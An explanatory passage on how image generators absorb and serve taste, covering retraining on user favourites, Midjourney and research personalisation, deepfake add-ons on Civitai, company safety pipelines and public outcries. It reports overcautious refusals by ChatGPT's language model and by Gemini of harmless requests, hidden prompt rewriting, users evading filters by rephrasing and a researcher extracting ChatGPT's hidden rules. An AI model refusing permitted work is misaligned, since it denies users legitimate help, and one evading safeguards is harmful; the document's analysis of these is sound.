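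This is the formula for retraining on a reward model, with β = 1/t. Ten mild rounds therefore have the same effect as one harsh round at β = 0.1. In the three-portrait example, C would rise from a third of the output to 43 per cent after one round and 93 per cent after ten, even though nobody set a harsh β or built a reward model. The change is slower with fewer candidates. If there are four, a picture's share can at most quadruple in a round.

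Ferbach and colleagues proved that, if developers train each new generator only on the favourites, all pictures eventually disappear except those that scored highest at the start, which keep their relative shares. The proof assumes that tastes never change, scores have an upper limit and each generator copies its training data perfectly.

Mixing in real pictures at every round limits the damage. The average score still rises, but the researchers proved that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the real pictures if favourites make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, the limit is a quarter. This limit is conservative, and a generator may remain stable with a larger share.

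The researchers illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A program stood in for the users. When it favoured airplanes, the generator drew almost nothing else after ten rounds. In a second test, the program favoured the pictures it could classify most confidently, regardless of class. The classes' shares of the generated pictures still became steadily more unequal, presumably because some classes were easier to recognise than others. When two-thirds of each round's training pictures were real, the shares stayed roughly even.

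In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker makes some of the choices to mislead the model, and a limited amount of real data is not enough to prevent the harm. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the simulated users' taste drift towards whatever the generator produces. They proved that, without real data, any kind of picture can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the output and the users' taste.

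In the main experiment, airplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When the simulated users started out preferring cats, cats took over. The simulated users cared about only one class from the beginning, and their taste moved just 1 per cent of the way towards the generator's output in each round, so the result is better evidence for the effect of repeated selection than of changing taste. When 90 per cent of the pictures in every round were real, the classes stayed close to even, whichever one the users had preferred.

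No comparable measurement exists for a commercial generator, and companies seldom disclose enough to make one possible. Some of their training practices could produce a similar effect, though. Krea fine-tuned FLUX.1 Krea partly on high-quality pictures made by its own Krea 1 model, according to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*. Midjourney retrains on its users' ratings. There is also little evidence that generated pictures change people's taste. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but those experiments tested writing, not pictures. The closest result for pictures, described earlier, is that very attractive generated faces made people judge ordinary faces more harshly.

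The choice of real pictures can matter as much as their number. Wei and colleagues simulated users who initially preferred airplanes, and tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8 per cent or more of the output. When half of the training data consisted of real pictures drawn evenly from all ten classes, all four had fallen below the target by the twentieth round. All four stayed above it when only a third of the data was real pictures, but chosen to favour the classes at risk. The method works only for classes that someone has thought to list, and in this test the researchers wrote the list themselves.

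## Adapting a generator to one user or one group

A company can avoid some of this averaging by recording each user's taste separately, which is called personalisation. The user rates pictures or supplies examples, and a program infers a taste profile from them. The generator then uses the profile when choosing details that the user's prompts leave out.

### Midjourney's profiles

Midjourney introduced personal profiles in June 2024. Until then, its models had filled the gaps in everyone's prompts with the combined preferences of the Midjourney community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. To get a profile, a user had to choose between pairs of pictures, or "like" pictures on the site, at least 200 times. Users could set the strength of the effect from 0 to 1,000. Each profile also came with a code that other people could add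 to their prompts to apply that profile to their own images.

The early effect of Midjourney's personalisation was modest. For Tom's Guide's *I just tried Midjourney's new 'Personalize' feature*, a journalist ran five prompts with and without his profile. He preferred the default picture twice and the personalised one twice, and couldn't decide on the fifth. He thought he needed to rank more pictures.

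In December 2024, Midjourney cut the minimum to 40 ratings. A profile should be fairly stable by 200, according to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, though 2,000 would still improve it. The company also let users keep several profiles and build mood boards, which are collections of reference pictures that steer the style without ratings. One example in The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support* combines 1970s holiday photographs of a canoe, a VW Beetle and mountain lakes. Mood boards give users more freedom than ratings because users can include pictures that Midjourney never offered them.

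Midjourney's version 7, released in April 2025, was the first with personalisation on by default, and users had to rate about 200 pictures to create a profile, the technology site Absolute Geeks reported. Midjourney kept personalisation consistent between versions 7 and 8.1. For version 8.2, the company promised pictures that would match each user's taste much better, especially for people who had rated many pictures, and a larger pool of pictures for building profiles. In October 2026, its test site added previews of styles and let users set different defaults for each folder of work, according to gen-ai.news' *Alpha Changelog* (2026). Midjourney doesn't appear to have published any figures on how often users prefer their personalised pictures, so the best measurements come from research.

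### Fifty numbers for one person

*Personalize at Test Time* represents each user by 50 numbers. The researchers started with about 512 visual attributes, such as moods, colour palettes and art styles. An AI model recorded which of them were present in each of 50,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic, and another program compressed the answers into 50 broader dimensions. The researchers then trained a scoring program to give any picture a score, s, on each dimension. A user's liking for a picture is

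r = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

The weights λ are the user's profile. The method finds them by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to that person's past choices.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, dark lighting and strong colour, and a user has weights of 2 and −1. A dim, fairly muted portrait with scores of 1 and 0.5 gets a total of 1.5. A bright, colourful one with scores of 0.2 and 1 gets −0.6. The difference is 2.1, so the formula predicts that this user will choose the dim portrait 89 per cent of the time.

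A few choices aren't enough to estimate 50 weights reliably. The method therefore splits each weight into a part shared by all users and a personal part, and penalizes large personal parts. The estimate of a user's taste stays close to the average when they have made few choices and moves away from it as they make more.

The program starts with random static. The generator turns the static into a picture, and the program scores the picture with the user's weights and adjusts the static to raise the score. This cycle repeats 30 times. The generator never changes, so the method can only find pictures that it could already produce.

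For the 631 Pick-a-Pic users in the study, personal weights predicted 77.1 per cent of the choices held back for testing, compared with 69.5 per cent for one set of weights shared by everyone. Personalised pictures then beat Stable Diffusion 3.5's default pictures in 63.0 per cent of comparisons. Adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt instead won 55.7 per cent. GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons, using ten of each user's past choices. The users never saw the pictures, so the 63 per cent reflects an AI model's estimate of their taste.

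*Premier* (2026) adapts the generator itself to each user's taste. It learns a list of numbers for each user and passes it, with the prompt, through small added components called adapters. These adjust how the generator treats each word, so "doctor" can have a slightly different effect for different users. For a new user with little history, *Premier* mixes the lists of earlier users and learns only the proportions.

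### What users preferred

For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 user ratings of 5,077 pictures made with FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, with 15 people rating each picture. They then trained a program to predict a person's rating from the picture, the prompt, personal details such as age and gender, and a list of numbers learned from that person's earlier ratings.

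A new user rates 15 pictures. The program finds the five known users with the most similar taste and averages their lists, giving closer matches more weight. To personalise a picture, a language model writes 20 versions of the prompt, FLUX.2 draws them all, and the program picks the picture it predicts the user will like best. The process can run for five rounds, so one request may require 100 pictures.

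The researchers tested the results with six people from the training data, who made 7,650 comparisons without knowing how each picture had come about. The last column below converts the ratings into expected win rates with the standard Elo formula:

| Picture adjusted to suit | Elo rating | Expected wins against the default |
|---|---|---|
| the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
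| nobody (the default) | 1016 | 50% |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, another general quality score | 922 | 37% |

Personalisation has an effect, but a small one. Nearly half of the gain over the default also appeared in pictures made for somebody else, so that part came from changes that many people like. Users in the dataset had rated 365 pictures on average, so a newcomer with 15 ratings would probably gain less. The poor results for the general scores add to earlier evidence that optimising too hard for average taste makes pictures worse.

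The program also does poorly where personalisation matters most. When two users disagreed about a pair of pictures, it predicted the right preference 61 per cent of the time for users it already had data on and 55 per cent for newcomers, while guessing would give 50. Across all pairs rated by newcomers, it was right 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.3 per cent for HPSv3, which has no information about the user. Many of those pairs were nearly tied, and accuracy rose to almost 80 per cent once the researchers excluded close calls. Even so, the program's predictions for newcomers seem to depend mostly on what people like in general.

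The method's handling of new users also raises a problem of representation. It always builds a new user's list by blending the lists of earlier raters, and only 156 people supplied the training ratings. Someone whose taste is unlike any of theirs will still get a blend of their tastes.

The same program can serve a group by averaging its members' lists. When Maerten and colleagues did this by age, the pictures for younger users had more saturated colours. They suggest that general quality scores favour strong colour because particular groups of annotators liked it. That is plausible, but their user study tested only individual profiles. A group average can also hide disagreement within the group, as a wider average does.

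### Add-ons that hobbyists train and share

Taste profiles mostly steer a generator toward things it can already draw. To teach it something new, people can fine-tune an openly released model, which anyone can download and modify. Many use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged.

A generator stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. For a grid W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner grids:

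new W = W + B × A

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 96,000 numbers, about 1 per cent as many. An add-on therefore takes little computing power to train and is easy to share, and anyone with the same base model can load it.

An illustrator could train a LoRA on her own ink drawings, or a community could train one on photographs of its traditional dress. This can add new kinds of picture, which preference votes can't do. A LoRA also gives users more authority than a profile does, because they choose the examples and the developer can't overrule them.

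Many hobbyists publish their add-ons on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, or on Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined 15,349 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on the two sites. The versions' names and descriptions suggested that about 14 per cent were for depicting identifiable people and 4 per cent for sexual pictures, with some overlap. Among the FLUX versions, 29 per cent were for depicting identifiable people. Across the whole sample, 96 per cent of such versions depicted women.

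A wider count on Civitai found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5 per cent of the models. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so their study can't show how many sexual likenesses people made. In their detailed sample, they found no sign that the people depicted had consented.

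Requests for paid work give a more direct view of demand. Civitai lets users offer payment for content they want, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) tracks these offers over 14 months. Adult content came to make up most requests, and some users asked for explicit pictures of real people, which the site prohibited. A fifth of the requesters made about half of the requests, so the totals reflect a fairly small group of heavy users more than the whole community.

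### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai already had rules against sexual depictions of real people and a way for them to request removal. In spring 2025, payment companies pressured the site into larger changes. It banned several kinds of sexual and self-harm content, stopped people from earning money from real people's likenesses, and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

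Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor and paused card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month, it banned all models designed to depict real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe and calling the removal "a requirement" of its payment partners (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Press coverage had also added to the pressure. In July, a similar site called Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

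Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made such models harder to find, although it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. The problem on Hugging Face also went beyond the re-uploads. In July 2026, the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman on request, according to Stan's (2026) *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

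In October 2025, Civitai turned its safe-for-work section into a standalone site that accepts cards. In April 2026, it moved its mature content to another address that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's sales page.

In this case, the payment companies could make the site change its rules, while users and the women depicted could not. The change protected some of those women, but nobody had to consult them about the rules. The same power also affects lawful work. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on Itch.io, a site for independent games, and quotes a warning that it harms "the future of arts and communication".

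### What private taste can't settle

Personalisation works well for disagreements about style. If one person wants gloomy portraits and another wants cheerful ones, a company doesn't have to decide who is right. But personalisation helps only those who use it. Companies seldom say how many users do, but most people probably keep the defaults, because building a profile takes effort and an occasional user gets little in return. Version 7 of Midjourney turned personalisation on by default, but users still had to rate images to build a profile. People who only see generated pictures in adverts or on social media can't personalise them.

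A profile can also hold people to their early choices. Somebody who rates 40 pictures while designing a horror film may later get a sinister birthday card. If users keep rating pictures that their profile has already shaped, they also see fewer alternatives that might change their minds. Midjourney's Style Creator, a tool for building a style by picking examples, is a small illustration of how much early choices can matter. The first pick matters most, according to *Midjourney Introduces 2 New Features*, from Future Tech Pilot's newsletter for Midjourney users. It recommends skipping the opening choices until something appealing appears. Separate profiles, mood boards and the option to turn personalisation off reduce the risk. There seem to be no long-term studies of whether people's profiles become narrower.

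A profile can learn a user's prejudices as easily as their tastes. A user who keeps choosing pictures of pale, young doctors may get more of them without ever asking. *Personalize at Test Time* acknowledges that personalisation may reinforce biased preferences and that a profile may reveal sensitive information about its owner. Midjourney's users can adjust the strength of a profile, but the company chooses the pictures they rate, so their control is limited.

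User satisfaction is the wrong measure when a picture harms someone else. A man who makes a sexual picture of a female colleague may be pleased with it, and that would count as a success under every method described above. She gave no ratings and has no profile, and giving her one would affect only the pictures she makes. A more accurate profile of him would only make the picture suit him better. Someone other than the user has to decide whether the generator may draw her.

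## Company rules, and when public pressure changes them

At most companies, staff decide whether a generator may draw that colleague. They write a policy and choose the programs that enforce it. OpenAI describes its programs in system cards, which are documents about a model's tests and safeguards. A request to ChatGPT has to pass checks on its wording before the generator starts. ChatGPT may then rewrite the request, and the picture has to pass another check before the user sees it.

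### The written policy

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban harassment, non-consensual intimate pictures, and unauthorised likenesses of real people that could pass for genuine. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans pornography and "the insulting of others", among other things, though the company may make exceptions for art, education, science and documentary work. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are stricter. They rule out gore and offensive pictures of public figures, and tell users to avoid nudity and "visually shocking or disturbing content", a description that would fit much of the serious art about war.

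Company staff wrote all these rules. Google also drew on user feedback and expert advice for Gemini's rules, according to its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*. Midjourney tells users that its decision making "is not a democracy", but that it takes feedback on moderation very seriously. Anyone can read the policies, and OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced one wrongly, though an appeal doesn't change the policy itself.

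Some people who write such rules doubt that they should. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in March 2025 why the company had loosened its image rules. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She argued that staff notice possible harms more easily than lost benefits, because nobody sees the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents. An earlier model had also refused to make the person in a picture heavier, or to make their eyes look more Asian, which unintentionally implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive.

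Her point about unseen losses is good, but the people who gain from a looser rule are often not the people it harms. OpenAI's staff still decided which kinds of discomfort counted as real harm. They handed over one decision by letting public figures opt out of being drawn. A politician can therefore block fake photographs of herself, and possibly cartoons too. Humility may not have been the only motive for loosening the rules, since The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* also mentions political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke".

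### Refusals before a picture exists

ChatGPT's language model reads a request first and can decline to start the image generator. Other programs then check the prompt for banned content. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows the drawback of letting the language model refuse requests. OpenAI ran its tests with only the automatic blocks on prompts and pictures, then again with the language model's refusals added. The arrows below run from the result without those refusals to the result with them.

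| Test prompts | Tests without a banned picture | Tests without a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| From outside testers, on violence, abuse and hate | 91.4% → 95.2% | 91.7% → 79.5% |
| Modelled on real use | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

On violence, abuse and hate, the refusals improved the safety score by about 4 percentage points and worsened the score for wrongful refusals by about 12. Those figures come from testers who were trying to break the system. On more realistic prompts, the extra layer made little difference to either score. But people make billions of pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, so even one wrongful refusal for every thousand pictures would mean millions a week.

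OpenAI deliberately made one check overcautious. When the model came out, users could not edit realistic pictures of children, so a classifier sorted uploads into those with a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. In a test with almost 4,000 pictures, it found 97 per cent of the children but correctly labelled only 78 per cent of the adults. Some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit photographs of themselves. OpenAI accepted this to protect children, and most people would probably agree with that decision.

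Users can also get around checks on wording by rephrasing a request. Someone who wanted a picture of blood could ask an early version of DALL·E 3 for "red liquid" instead, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). When a check blocks a request, the user often can't tell which program blocked it or under which rule, so the decision is hard to contest.

### Rewriting the prompt

If a request gets through, ChatGPT may change it. With DALL·E 3, it removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and added details about people. Its hidden instructions also let it replace the name of any artist who had lived in the last 100 years with adjectives describing the artist's style, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*.

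OpenAI adjusted the rewriting after a trial with a small group of users. The people in the trial's pictures were mostly white, young and female, so the company instructed ChatGPT to describe people in more varied ways. The trial users influenced the product because their requests exposed the pattern, but OpenAI decided what to do about it.

Early versions of the rewriting sometimes mistakenly added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI scored how well different versions produced what it considered ideal behaviour. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting program would have brought it to 77.1, but OpenAI left that program out of the first release for the sake of speed and user experience.

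In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben got ChatGPT to reveal a rule that image descriptions should state each person's gender and ancestry, with different ancestries given "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later, according to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026). It would not have matched any real population, since no country has equal numbers of people from every ancestry.

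Users could find the results baffling. One developer asked for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. In the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a user who had discovered the practice by accident wanted OpenAI to disclose it so that developers could decide whether to use the product. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* calls the rewriting a "stealth moderation system". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that developers receive the new wording along with the picture, so the rewriting isn't completely hidden, although they see it only afterward.

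Rewriting prompts can also make a generator less useful. Popular AI describes an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures by writing prompts. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58 per cent of that advantage. Copying a picture takes more precision than most requests do, so the loss is probably much smaller for somebody who only wants a picture of "a good doctor".

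By 2025, OpenAI's defaults had become more varied. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", the share of people drawn as white fell from 90 per cent with DALL·E 3 to 67 per cent with the new model, and the share of men from 86 to 79 per cent. The high share of men seems to conflict with the DALL·E 3 trial, which produced mostly pictures of women. The results probably differ because trial users wrote their own prompts, while the later test used a fixed set. A company can therefore find opposite biases in the same model, depending on which prompts it examines.

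### Checking the finished picture

A system can also avoid making a banned picture without refusing the request. When a classifier detected sexual content in a picture from DALL·E 3, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the new picture away from such content. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has a "thinking" mode that turns harmful requests into harmless ones. In tests with prompts designed to break the rules, 22.0 per cent of pictures made in standard mode were unacceptable, compared with 6.7 per cent in thinking mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Changing the picture is gentler than refusing but may be harder to contest, because the result can look like a misunderstanding.

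The last safety classifier checks the finished picture. In the same tests, the standard mode made 685 unacceptable pictures out of 3,112. This classifier caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught another 60, so 27 got past both. An AI grader decided which pictures were unacceptable, using the consensus of ten judgements for each.

OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual content shows how indirectly human judgement can enter a classifier. Like the LAION beauty predictor, the classifier used CLIP to describe a picture and a small program to score the description. OpenAI first labelled the training pictures by their prompts, but some unsafe prompts had produced harmless pictures. It then relabelled the pictures with a Microsoft program, after checking 1,024 of them by hand to choose the cut-off score.

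The classifier still tended to miss pictures in which only a small area was sexual. Engineers created training examples by pasting sexual pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones, and later had the classifier check three sections of each picture. Together with the earlier improvements, these changes raised the share of 64 hard cases that it caught from 1.6 to 78.1 per cent, and reduced the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flagged in another test from 22.3 to 10.4 per cent. Another company's program partly determined which pictures counted as indecent, and DALL·E 3's users had no way to examine the judgements behind its scores.

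People review some requests as well. Contractors read the prompts and view the pictures that users submit to Microsoft's Copilot, according to gen-ai.news' *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (2026), which summarises an investigation by 404 Media. Companies also use policy raters, people trained to judge pictures by the company's written safety policy. The next section considers how far the public shares such standards.

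OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports how often hostile test prompts led to a banned picture reaching the user. The rate was 1.09 per cent for the main model and 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike the 2025 card, this one gives no rate of wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safeguards have become more precise or just stricter.

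### A president as a toddler

Suppose somebody asks for a cartoon of a serving president as a toddler smashing a model of the parliament. OpenAI cited satire and political speech in 2025 as reasons to allow pictures of public figures. Midjourney bans "offensive or inflammatory images" of them. The policy that SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, brought into force in August bans pictures that defame people or show them in a "false light", a term from US law for misleading portrayals. On paper, the companies would treat the cartoon quite differently:

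| Company | Closest rule | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | allows adult public figures unless they opt out | yes, unless the president has opted out |
| SpaceXSI | bans defamation and "false light" | yes, if nobody could take it for fact |
| Google | bans insults, with possible exceptions for art | depends on the exception |
| Midjourney | bans offensive or inflammatory pictures of public figures | probably no |

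These answers follow the text of the rules, and the products may behave differently. The number of versions could also matter, because OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit campaign messages at scale. A campaign that used ChatGPT to adapt the cartoon for fifty groups of voters would break the rules.

OpenAI's answer might change if the cartoon showed a prophet instead of a president. The card for Images 2.5 lists "religious satire" among the kinds of content its safeguards should protect against. It doesn't define the term, so the company may have only hateful pictures in mind. But read literally, the list would mean that ChatGPT can mock political leaders but not religious ones. People would be divided over that rule, and no company in the table reports having asked them about it.

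Companies also differ on nudity in art. Midjourney tells users to avoid it, while Google might allow it as an artistic exception. Under its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy, Meta allows photographs of real paintings and sculptures of nudes on its social networks but removes AI-generated nudity, even when it doesn't look realistic. The company says it removes sexual imagery by default to keep out non-consensual and underage content.

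### DALL·E 2 and Gemini: opposite complaints

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, and early users flagged stereotyped pictures. On 18 July, the company announced that prompts describing people without stating their race or gender would now produce pictures meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. Complaints contributed to this change within about three months, although OpenAI chose the remedy. Also in July, according to Popular AI, somebody making a storyboard complained on OpenAI's forum that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next.

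Google had the opposite problem in February 2024. Within about three weeks of the launch of Gemini's new image feature, users were sharing pictures it had made of Black and Asian people as German soldiers in the Second World War. Google paused the generation of all pictures of people and, on 23 February, published an explanation that called the results "embarrassing and wrong". It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. It said Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

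Pressure from users and the press brought about the pause, without an order from a regulator or court. It lasted about six months, until Google let paying users make pictures of people again with a newer model. The episode may have influenced other companies too. OpenAI's 2025 card includes a test of prompts such as "the founding fathers", where showing people of varied ancestry would be a mistake. OpenAI's newer model produced what the company expected in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for DALL·E 3.

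Both groups of users had a point. A default that makes every doctor white is a poor one, and so is a rule that ignores the prompt's subject. The groups pushed for opposite changes, and neither outcry helped the companies learn what most users wanted in the ordinary cases in between.

### Grok: a rule without enforcement

xAI had rules for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, but didn't enforce them. The company's policy already prohibited pornographic pictures of real people and any sexualisation of children. Yet from the summer of 2025, people used Grok's account on X to make sexually explicit pictures of real people, mostly women and girls, without their consent. By early January 2026, requests for suggestive or "undressed" pictures averaged nearly 6,700 an hour, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that rates technology for families.

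On 2 January, the French government accused Grok of producing "clearly illegal" content, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). A week later, xAI limited image tools on X to paying subscribers but left the separate Grok app open to everyone, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports. This reduced the number of people who could make sexualized images on X, but paying customers still could.

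The pressure continued as Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. On 14 January, the company announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing, including for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That evening, reporters could still make such pictures in the Grok app with a free account, according to a report copied in techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026).

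The announced block came 12 days after the French accusation, but roughly half a year after the first abuse. Governments, mostly outside the United States, seem to have prompted the block. California's attorney general was investigating, but Grok kept running in the US "with limited government intervention", according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

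The block was also incomplete. Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still available on Grok in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Several rival tools refused the reporters' prompts, though Google's Gemini rejected one and accepted another. In August, xAI's policy listed "undressing or nudifying real persons" among its examples of banned uses, apparently for the first time, judging by the earlier version. The old rule already covered the worst of these pictures, so clearer wording will help only if xAI enforces it.

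### Meta: three days

Meta launched its Muse Image generator on 7 July 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). One feature let users mention any public Instagram account in a prompt and have the generator use that account's photographs (Miller, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*, 2026). The feature was on by default, but account holders could opt out.

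Users posted instructions for turning the feature off. The actor Hannah Einbinder publicly criticised the default, according to The News International's *Meta scraps AI image feature after privacy backlash* (2026), and the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. On 10 July, three days after the launch, Meta removed the feature and admitted it had "missed the mark", according to Veiga's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). The rest of Muse Image stayed available.

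Meta gave up only one way of using the tool, which was exactly what critics had asked for, though some reports said it had scrapped the tool. The speed is less surprising than it looks, because the company could switch the feature off without retraining the generator, and very few people could have come to depend on it in three days.

### Artists who want their work removed

Artists have made a harder demand, that developers remove their work from training data. In 2022, Spawning, a company founded by artists, opened a website where people could search LAION's collection and mark their own works for exclusion. That December, Stability AI promised to leave the marked works out when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023, Spawning had recorded about 80 million opted-out works, most of them through agreements with websites that host images.

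Stability AI made the promise within months, without a court order. But the promise could not change earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on the pictures and which anyone could download. Artists also had to find and mark their own works, because developers could use anything left unmarked. Stability AI has said little about what its later models were trained on, so artists can't easily check whether it kept its promise.

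OpenAI made a different concession. Its 2025 model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, and after artists raised concerns, the company added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. The Decoder reports that OpenAI still allowed the styles of studios, and users made many pictures that looked like the films of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The refusal also doesn't remove what the model has learned, so somebody who describes a painter's brushwork and colours without giving a name may still get a close imitation.

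For artists, a refusal to accept prompts that name them is therefore mostly symbolic unless the developer also changes the model's training data. It can still help a living illustrator, because a client who can't get her style by typing her name has more reason to hire her.

### What the law requires

Most laws on generated pictures deal with real people's likenesses, child abuse or labels. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies only once somebody has published or threatened to publish a picture, so it doesn't stop a generator from making one. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create such a picture of an adult without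 consent, or to ask somebody else to create it.

In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. They require developers to mark generated pictures in a way software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. For obviously artistic or satirical works, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. OpenAI puts invisible watermarks and information about origin in pictures from Images 2.5. EU law also gives copyright holders a right, stronger than a company's promise, to reserve their works from commercial data mining. Makers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting those reservations.

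China goes furthest in regulating content. Its 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens the state. It may therefore be illegal for a Chinese service to produce political satire that OpenAI's rules allow. Unlike online outcry, the rules are binding, but Chinese users cannot change them through free elections.

The law can also determine what a product does in each country. After the January outcry, X said it would stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in a state of undress in places where such pictures are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Under that policy, a woman's protection could depend on the law where someone else typed the prompt. But legislators can set a rule in advance and attach penalties to it, which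 Grok's critics could not do.

### Who gets heard

Public outcry is effective, and it works fastest on features that a company can simply turn off. Meta turned its feature off in three days. Grok's restrictions took more pressure and kept failing, because the company had to distinguish forbidden edits from permitted ones. Removing an artist's influence from a trained model is harder still. The payment companies that changed Civitai's rules could also cut off its income, which ordinary critics can't do.

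Outcry represents the public poorly. SAG-AFTRA speaks for performers whose faces are valuable, and Einbinder has won an Emmy. Grok users had been altering pictures of women and girls since the summer, but no block was announced until governments intervened. Being well known isn't always enough, either. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Grok's owner, Elon Musk, went to court in January over explicit deepfakes of her. Outcry also favours people who already have an audience on the networks where it spreads, and it doesn't show how many people disagree. Nobody knows what share of Gemini's users wanted less variety in its pictures, or what share of DALL·E 2's users wanted more.

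The public's authority is weaker still. In each of these episodes, people objected to something a company had already released, and the company designed what came next. Public figures who use OpenAI's opt-out have more lasting control, but only over pictures of themselves. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" people. The question was fair, because most victims of deepfakes aren't famous enough for a model to reproduce their faces unless somebody uploads a photograph of them.

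To raise an outcry, people also need evidence they can point to. In the 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI wrote that the people the model generated by default matched "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty". It warned that such pictures could make viewers unhappy with their bodies and leave less room for other body types and cultures' standards. OpenAI described rewriting prompts to address race and gender, but gave no remedy for beauty. In its 2025 card, it measured gender, race and skin tone but not beauty, and the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no results on any of the four.

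No comparable outcry seems to have followed. A single picture of a handsome doctor looks harmless. The pattern appears only when someone compares many pictures, and hardly any users have a reason to do that.

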